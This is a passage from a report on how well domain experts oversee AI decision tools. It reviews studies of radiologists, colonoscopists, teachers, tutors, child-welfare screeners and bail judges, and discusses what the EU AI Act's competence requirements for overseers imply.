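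The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. The average effect ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3. Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. None did, alone or in combination. Previous use of AI tools is only a rough measure of AI literacy, but if familiarity with AI were the main thing an overseer needed, one would expect previous use to make some difference.

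The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Yu and colleagues measured the benefit across all of the AI's predictions, most of which were nearly right. In about 176,000 of the radiologists' judgements, the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference, and it reduced their error by 0.7 points on average. In only 371 judgements was the prediction more than 80 points off, and it increased their error by about 17 points. If the experienced radiologists had ignored all of those very bad predictions, their average benefit would have risen by less than 0.04 points, far too little for the study to detect. So radiologists could differ greatly in how well they catch rare, serious errors and still show the same average benefit.

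The studies also differed in whom they compared. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at six years of experience, whereas the beginners in the mammography experiment had five months. Experience may matter a lot in the first years and much less after that. The mammography study also measured experience as time spent on the task itself, which is closer to domain expertise than years since qualifying.

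Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally more accurate with it. A test of unaided reading can therefore help in choosing overseers, because it gives some indication of how good their final judgements will be, even though it does not predict how much the AI will help them. Tested skill also mattered in face matching, while the passport officers' years in the job did not.

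Such tests need separate sets of cases for the aided and unaided readings. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit most from AI, but this pattern disappeared when they used different cases. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without help, and a careless analyst could attribute that improvement to the AI. A hospital that made this mistake with its own records could conclude that its weakest readers are best suited to working with AI.

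### Whether expertise lasts once AI is in routine use

All these studies measured people's skill at one moment. But an overseer may work with a system for years, and someone who relies on AI for part of a task gets less practice at that part. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a resulting loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. These doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on their screen. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

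Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, and from then on used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

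These doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before they ever used AI to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, a little lower than before they ever used it, although that difference could be due to chance.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who do that many more examinations in the same time may hurry, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each one took. Hurrying would lower detection both with and without AI, which would fit the modest 25.3%. The patients also differed somewhat between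 the two periods, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. People with decades of practice seem unlikely to lose an ability in three months, but they could easily stop looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. The difference matters to an employer because a doctor whose attention has slipped may still pass a test, where everyone tries hard, and the decline would show only in routine work.

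The study drew several letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, object to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They call the change "skill reallocation", because doctors whom a tool relieves of one task may pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That is a reasonable answer for the use of AI in general, but overseers especially need to keep those skills because their job is to recognise misleading output. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, worry more about trainees, who might learn to look for the AI's marks and never learn to search systematically. The reply to the letters describes the study as a way of generating hypotheses and calls for proper trials.

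The 2026 evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

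| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started, adjusting for differences between patients where necessary. There could still have been a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they had never come to rely on it.

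Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Attention might lapse only while people expect to have the AI most of the time. This is speculative, but a deployer's situation is closer to the Polish study, because its overseers will keep using the system.

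Researchers in Japan also found no decline in their doctors' unaided detection after AI was introduced. In their February 2026 letter, *Reply to Henry and East*, they write that doctors with high detection rates may even have learned from the AI. They add that studies of this question differ too much in length, population and method to settle it. Their own study ran for three years, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors' skills can change over such a period for reasons unrelated to AI.

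Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees who have AI from the start never acquire the skill at all. If that happened in mammography, today's beginners would not become veterans who resist wrong suggestions. The little direct evidence suggests the opposite, but it covers too few doctors to settle the matter. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results after training with AI than after conventional training.

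### Keeping overseers competent

Article 26(2) is most naturally read as requiring overseers to have the necessary competence for as long as they do the job. A deployer could therefore appoint a suitable person and later be in breach if that person lost the necessary competence, even if the system had not changed. The colonoscopy studies are too weak to show that this will happen, but they suggest that testing overseers only when they are appointed is inadequate, particularly where the job includes finding what the system has missed.

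Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The results would be easier to interpret if the hospital also had a record of how people performed before it introduced the system. The Polish centres could detect a change only because they had such a record and because a trial switched the AI off on some days. A hospital that always leaves its system on will have neither comparison. Patients examined on days without AI may lose a real benefit, which is a reason to use simulation where it is realistic enough. But simulation would be worse at revealing lapses in attention, since people know they are being watched.

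Nobody has shown that such practice works. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". According to Diagnostic Imaging, Pascal Baltzer, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on the mammography experiment, recommends continuous feedback and regular comparison of radiologists' performance. The feedback would have to cover cases in which the AI was wrong as well as unaided work, because readers in the aneurysm study who did equally well on their own reacted quite differently to a false mark.

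## Teachers and tutors checking AI grading and feedback

A wrong essay mark from an AI system can easily stand, because experienced examiners may disagree about what an answer deserves and no later test can settle the matter, as a biopsy can for a radiologist's diagnosis. The AI Act nevertheless treats these systems as strictly as medical ones. Annex III, point 3(b), lists systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, explains that universities using them take on a deployer's duties. They must appoint competent overseers, keep the system's logs and tell candidates about its use. A tool that only prepares a human evaluation may not count as high-risk.

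Schools and universities will probably appoint overseers who can already mark. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), which discusses Estonia's national exams, assumes that teachers or trained assessors will keep responsibility for the final scores. The main practical question is therefore whether this domain expertise is enough.

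### Experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing, and gives a reason for each score. It assesses teaching rather than learners, so point 3(b) probably does not cover it, but checking its scores is much like checking marks against a rubric. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan and gave them 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They first scored every video on ten criteria without AI. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. Their instructions to the experts included a warning that the system could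 be wrong, but did not mention these changes.

The analysis compared 26 of these seeded errors with 80 scores that were within a point of the reference score. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous (the study's "false positives") and 40% of those that were too harsh (its "false negatives"). They also rejected 10% of the scores within a point of the reference. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two points to 41% for three and 55% for four, which is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores.

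The break-even condition from the loan example shows what these rates would mean in practice. If a deployer reversed every output that its overseers flagged, total errors would fall only if the system's error rate *e* satisfied

$$e > \frac{f}{c+f} = \frac{0.10}{0.44+0.10} \approx 0.19$$

So the system would have to be wrong in more than about 19% of its outputs. EduPanel was wrong much less often. Of the 86 scores that the researchers had not changed, 6 (7%) were more than a point off. In 1,000 scores with that error rate, the experts would catch about 31 of the 70 errors and wrongly flag about 93 correct scores. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because a score has five possible values, and an expert who rejects a correct 4 may replace it with a 3, which is still within a point.

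The study is small, and its catch rate may overstate or understate the rate for real errors. Dong and colleagues removed seeded errors that experts could not verify from the video, so the rest were probably easier to catch than the mistakes an AI system makes on its own. The reference scores came from one researcher, who had read both the AI's comments and the experts' ratings. The experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately with each other, so some of their false alarms may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

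In one natural example, the narrator of a biology video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before cell division begins. EduPanel detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts knew about teaching, but not necessarily about biology. A school that wants an overseer with domain expertise must decide which domain the job requires, like the manufacturer with its ship's engineer.

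### Noticing an error and changing the grade

The experts in Taiwan seldom revised their own scores after seeing EduPanel's. They changed 21% of their 312 ratings where the AI's score was a seeded error, and 17% of the 960 where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude, correctly, that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But in this experiment, leaving the rating unchanged was often right, because the experts had already given their own scores and could keep them if they thought the AI's were wrong.

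Grading software may let the AI's mark stand until a teacher changes it. A teacher who notices an error and does nothing leaves the student with the wrong mark. To correct it, the teacher has to be sure enough to overrule the system, choose a new mark and take responsibility for it. Giving an agreement rating requires none of this, so a catch rate based on such ratings may be higher than the share of errors that teachers would correct.

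*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh for some of the exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposal came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

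When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. The study's regression estimated the difference at 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap from the fair mark when teachers thought the proposal came from a colleague. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

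Teachers needed little domain expertise to find the fair mark, because the list already showed which answers were right. The harsh proposal was three points from the fair mark, yet on average the teachers closed only about half of that gap. Some may have thought the one wrong answer deserved a heavier penalty. That could explain part of the remaining gap under both labels, but not the difference between the labels, because each teacher saw a randomly chosen label.

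Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the AI most. A school might well choose one of them to oversee its new grading system. In the experiment, however, each teacher marked one exercise in an online survey, and no real pupil's grade depended on it. A teacher who has to explain a mark to a parent might take more care.

### Trained tutors who rejected good advice

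The Greek teachers trusted a harsh AI mark too much. In an American experiment, trained tutors also had the opposite problem of trusting AI too little. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 non-tutors from the recruitment platform Prolific. Everyone completed a short lesson on effective praise, which recognises something specific that a student did and connects it to effort. They then judged whether tutors' messages to students met this standard. They judged one set of 20 messages without AI and the other sets with a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers selected the messages so that the AI was right 80% of the time.

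Four versions of the interface showed the AI's verdict, and some added a written explanation, highlighted text or both. The figures for AI advice in this table are averages across these four versions.

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Non-tutors without AI | Non-tutors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all messages | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Wrong judgements where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
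| Wrong judgements where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

With AI advice, the non-tutors were more accurate overall because they accepted more of its correct verdicts, though they were also misled more often when it was wrong. The tutors rejected more of the advice, both good and bad, and gained little from it.

The tutors, whose average age was 22, were about as accurate as the non-tutors when working without AI. Their training gave them no measurable advantage at this task, so they were not the more expert group if domain expertise is defined as demonstrated skill. They were also no better at telling the AI's wrong verdicts from its right ones. Their catch rate was about 30% with a false-alarm rate of 18%, compared with 20% and 11% for the non-tutors, and both pairs of averages give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4. The groups differed in their criterion, meaning that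 tutors needed less evidence to overrule the AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors' scepticism or confidence in their own expertise may explain this.

The written explanations made participants more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they did not help participants tell its correct verdicts from its errors either. When tutors saw a written explanation instead of the verdict alone, their share of wrong judgements rose from 66% to 75% where the AI was wrong and fell from 21% to 16% where it was right. Participants also took longer when they had an explanation, but were not significantly more accurate.

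### Why the better average performer can be the worse overseer

Someone who accepted every AI verdict in the tutoring experiment would have been right 80% of the time. That is higher than the average in both groups, but this person would have caught none of the AI's errors. Average accuracy with AI is therefore a poor measure of how well someone oversees it, especially when the AI is usually right.

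At the rates in the table, the AI would misjudge 200 of 1,000 messages. Non-tutors would miss about 159 of these errors and reject about 86 correct verdicts, leaving 245 final judgements wrong. Tutors would miss only about 139 errors but reject about 145 correct verdicts, leaving 284 wrong. Because tutors catch 20 more errors but reject 59 more correct verdicts, they would be the better overseers only if a missed error did about three times as much harm as a rejected correct verdict. This could be so if a flag merely sent a student's exam to a second examiner, while a missed error made the student fail.

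The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If each group's catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the tutors would make fewer errors in total once the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. People might become more suspicious of such a poor system, so the exact figure means little. But a deployer that tests overseers with a system much better or worse than its own could choose the wrong ones.

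*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) supports the general point with a reanalysis of a much larger dataset of 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. Some of them received AI advice with an explanation but could not question the AI. Advice helped people when it was right, but on every question where it was wrong, people with advice did worse than people working alone. Participants differed in both the quality of their own judgement and how much they deferred to the AI, so a high score could reflect good judgement or just a habit of agreeing with an AI that happened to be accurate.

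### Overseers who graded everything again

Unlike these experiments, the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* let people decide for themselves how to organise the checking. Twelve people with grading experience in psychology or computer science worked in groups of three and had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They received two exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution and the AI's points. The organisers told them that exam regulations required a person to check the grading and identify possible errors.

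Nobody had told the participants how to oversee a grader, so most began as they would normally grade, marking every test themselves, and then compared their points with the AI's. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. All four groups later called this approach inefficient, and participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One said that the layout of the answers had made them revert to "old habits of grading exams".

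On reflection, the groups thought of ways to check only some of the tests:

- They could look for points the AI had awarded wrongly, by learning its strengths and weaknesses and concentrating on zero marks, full marks and unusual answers, where they expected it to do worse.
- They could review students just below the pass mark, so that nobody failed because of an AI error.
- They could start with the answers in which the AI had least confidence.
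- They could pick the tests that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which would save effort but has no obvious connection with where the errors are.

The groups also designed their interfaces to keep themselves from regrading. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it encourages a decision on each one. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

The workshops did not measure how many errors any of these strategies would catch, but research on grading gives some idea. Borderline cases deserve attention because an error too small to matter for most students can decide whether someone at a grade boundary passes. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that an AI system's total scores on handwritten university exams correlated at 0.97 with human scores but were 0.68 marks higher on average. It concludes that AI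 grading is reliable enough to assist instructors but not to replace them for students near a boundary.

However, that system was slightly too generous, and the workshop participants wanted to review narrow fails. A generous system wrongly passes students just above the pass mark, and a reviewer who checks only narrow fails would miss them. The participants' reasons were partly moral. One thought that too many points did not hurt a student, and another felt bad about taking points away. Students are also unlikely to complain about a mark that is too high, so overseers may hear little about these errors. An overseer who knew whether the system was too generous or too strict could check both sides of the pass mark, or mainly the side where its errors fall.

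Checking only borderline cases would also miss gross errors, such as an excellent exam that the AI failed completely. Checking a random sample of the other exams could reveal some of these errors and show how often the system is wrong, which overseers need to know to judge how suspicious to be of its grades.

For some kinds of work, selective checking may not save much effort. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) considers sending an answer to a person when several AI models give it different marks. This takes little effort and works well for structured questions with one right answer. For graded or holistic marking, choosing a fixed number of answers this way is little better than choosing them at random, and the study concludes that people must either mark everything or moderate the results afterwards. The workshop participants who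 regraded every test may therefore have been right to do so for essays, but they could not do it properly in 15 seconds per answer.

### Whether oversight is a skill of its own

The workshop participants could grade but did not at first know how to oversee a grader. This suggests that overseeing is a separate skill, and Riedl and Weidmann found a similar distinction between working alone and working with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. A statistical model that treated these as two abilities fitted the results much better than a model with one. The two abilities were correlated, at 0.64 on the highest estimate, but the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked better with it, but were no better at solving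 problems alone.

However, their participants could question the chatbot and ask it to try again. An overseer who receives a finished grade has fewer ways to use such a talent. The result makes it plausible that oversight is a separate skill, but the study did not measure that skill.

In a programming experiment, people with more programming skill caught more of an AI's mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Some of its programs passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect, much as a plausible grade can rest on a misread answer. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners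 and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects, and participants who had missed one were usually confident in their work.

Oversight therefore seems to require other skills in addition to domain expertise. A good marker can tell whether an answer deserves 4 points or 8. An overseer must also decide which answers to look at, how much evidence to require before overruling the system, and when to stop checking. Ordinary marking gives little practice in these decisions, because a marker reads every answer and has no other grade to overrule.

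Training for a particular grading system could cover them. Overseers would need to know roughly how often the system is wrong, on what kinds of answer, and whether it usually errs by being too harsh or too generous. They would also need to know whether their job is to regrade, to sample or to review particular cases, and what happens to a grade after they flag it. Practice would have to include correct grades as well as wrong ones. Otherwise the training might just lead them to flag grades on less evidence, and they would end up like the tutors, who caught more errors only by rejecting more good advice.

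Goulas and colleagues are developing a training programme for teachers on AI oversight. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. This offers some support for showing people their mistakes, though practice with the task may explain part of the improvement.

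Such lessons may fade quickly, though. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to repeat the practice during the job.

Knowledge of a system's weak points can also go out of date when the underlying model changes. When EduPanel ran on Google's Gemini model, its scores averaged 0.67 points above the reference on visual criteria, compared with 0.24 points on criteria that depended on the spoken content. An overseer could learn to check the visual scores first. But when the same system ran on a GPT model from OpenAI, visual scores were barely above the reference on average, while the scores as a whole moved further from it. A teacher trained on the Gemini version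 would then look for errors in the wrong place, even though the product had the same name and perhaps the same interface.

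## Caseworkers, civil servants and judges overruling risk scores

Unlike participants in the experiments on faces, diagnoses and grades, public officials who work with risk scores decide real cases. Their scores also sometimes contain errors that nobody planned, whereas researchers usually chose which outputs would be wrong in the experiments. Officials' records can show whether they overrule the right scores, although it is harder to establish which scores were wrong.

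### A fault in a child-welfare score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to estimate how likely each child is to be taken into care or reported again. It turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score for any child in the report. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate.

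For more than a year, some of the tool's risk scores were wrong because live database queries returned zeros where the records contained something else. Most of the errors were small, and the tool appeared to be working normally. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners had seen up to December 2017 with scores recalculated later, then looked at cases with similar displayed scores. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of these cases whether the score was right or wrong.

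| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all other cases | about 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |

The screeners compensated well for scores that were too low. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whether or not the label appeared, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They also seem to have chosen the right families to investigate. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

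The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled cases. The rate for all labelled cases was 34%, so the rate for correctly labelled ones was nearly a third, or somewhat lower. The first figure resembles a catch rate and the last a false-alarm rate, but declining to investigate a correctly labelled case is not necessarily a mistake, because the label only predicts what may happen to a child, and a screener can have a good reason to think that an investigation would not help. Screeners may also have been reluctant to dismiss a high score because a missed case of abuse can end in a child's death.

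These results do not show that screeners noticed the fault. Screeners assessed each report and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, so even a screener who ignored the score would have "corrected" its errors. However, they did pay some attention to the score. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of equivalent cases before, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

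De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the screeners could hear the allegation and look up the correct records themselves, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. A list of the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, but screeners might instead have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

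### Why screeners disagreed with the tool

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors at the same office in July 2021. By then the county had fixed the fault and was using a second version of the tool, but staff still often disagreed with it.

Caseworkers told the researchers that the tool did not properly take the current allegation into account. In one case, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended against investigating, but the caseworker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had been similar. Another family scored 20, the maximum, after many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. The caseworker saw no point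 in investigating because the child was already in custody.

Staff also believed that the tool overestimated the risk in families who used many public services and underestimated it in families who could pay for private ones, about whom the county had fewer records. This system-specific knowledge helped them decide which scores to doubt, but they still needed domain expertise to judge how dangerous a situation was for a particular child. They did not always make that judgment alone, since a supervisor reviewed each caseworker's report and staff discussed difficult cases across their desks.

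It is harder to tell whether the workers' decisions were better than the tool's. Cheng and colleagues compared them with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child was taken into care within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. On this measure, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while the workers using the tool were right for 46.5%.

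The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The order reversed, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure is also doubtful, because an investigation can lead to a child being taken into care, which is the outcome used to judge whether the investigation was needed. Screeners also consider immediate danger and whether an investigation would help, neither of which the tool predicts.

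The finding about race held after the correction. The hypothetical policy would have led to investigations for 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 7.1 points. It had been 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers mostly avoided a disparity that automation would have created. In a field experiment on child protection, however, *Better Together* (2025) found that access to a risk score reduced existing racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores.

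### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

Bail decisions have a clearer aim, so the quality of overrides is easier to judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law directs bail judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk from facts such as age and prior arrests, and recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule it for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and overruled the algorithm in 18% of them. They released more than half of the defendants it recommended detaining.

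A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one simply because the lenient judge releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M<sub>j</sub>* is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge *j* released. *M<sub>s(j)</sub>* is the estimated rate if the court had released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. For example, the estimate is 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A positive difference means the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking increased misconduct.

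Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the defendants they released is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers could extrapolate from the pattern across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released all of them.

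They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The people they detained were therefore, on average, no more dangerous than the people they released, and probably less so.

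The judges had the authority to overrule the algorithm and knew how it worked, since all of them had received training on the risk scoring system and a list of the factors behind it. But most could not tell when to overrule it. In that respect they resemble the tutors who rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its bad advice.

The judges may have been pursuing some other goal, but the most obvious ones, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups fairly, would not easily explain the results. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. More accurate judges also tended to treat racial groups more fairly. The method cannot rule out every other motive.

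### What the better judges did

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This does not seem to be luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges most likely to do worse than the algorithm with the rest. The second group is larger than the best 10% and probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

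Neither years of experience, a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor, nor how often a judge overruled the algorithm predicted which group the judge belonged to. The only significant predictor was a past career in the police. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with so many characteristics tested, this could be a coincidence. A court could not have identified its best overseers from their CVs, just as the passport office could not have identified its best face matchers from their length of service.

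The two groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The better judges seem to have gained their advantage from facts the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat to others.

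The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts, with no detectable fall in misconduct. The better judges showed no such reaction.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to demand money for bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter and giving them regular feedback on defendants who committed misconduct after release. This feedback would reveal only mistaken releases, because judges never learn whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct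 if released.

### Pressure to follow a recommendation

Officials may also follow a recommendation to avoid the consequences of disagreeing with it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for instance, the judge takes the blame alone unless the algorithm recommended release.

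American immigration officers reacted very differently from the Allegheny screeners when their tool became a less reliable guide to whom they could release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, and recommendations to detain became much more common. Officers overruled those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the officers' decisions to release. The officers presumably had as much experience after the change as before. If supervisors reverse an officer's overrides, training the officer more will make little difference to the outcome.

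European evidence on public officials comes mainly from experiments. In survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this effect was the same for both sources.

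A later experiment with Dutch civil servants again found no greater deference to the algorithm, but the difference by ethnic background did not reappear. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk-scoring algorithm to select people for checks. The scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination, so the result might not hold at other times or in other countries.

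The Dutch experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a person, which is a narrower question than whether they trust it too much. Someone who defers too readily to every adviser would treat the algorithm and the person alike, so the experiments would not detect the excessive deference. The Greek teachers, by contrast, sometimes deferred more to an AI system than to a colleague.

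### Which of these uses would be high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act covers some of these uses more clearly than others. A bail algorithm would probably be high-risk under point 8, which includes systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and apply the law to them. But the Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, so a provider would first have to make sure its system was legal. Point 7 covers systems that public authorities use to assess the risks posed by people entering a country or already there, which would probably include the immigration tool. A system that evaluates teachers' performance for their employer would come under point 4, on employment.

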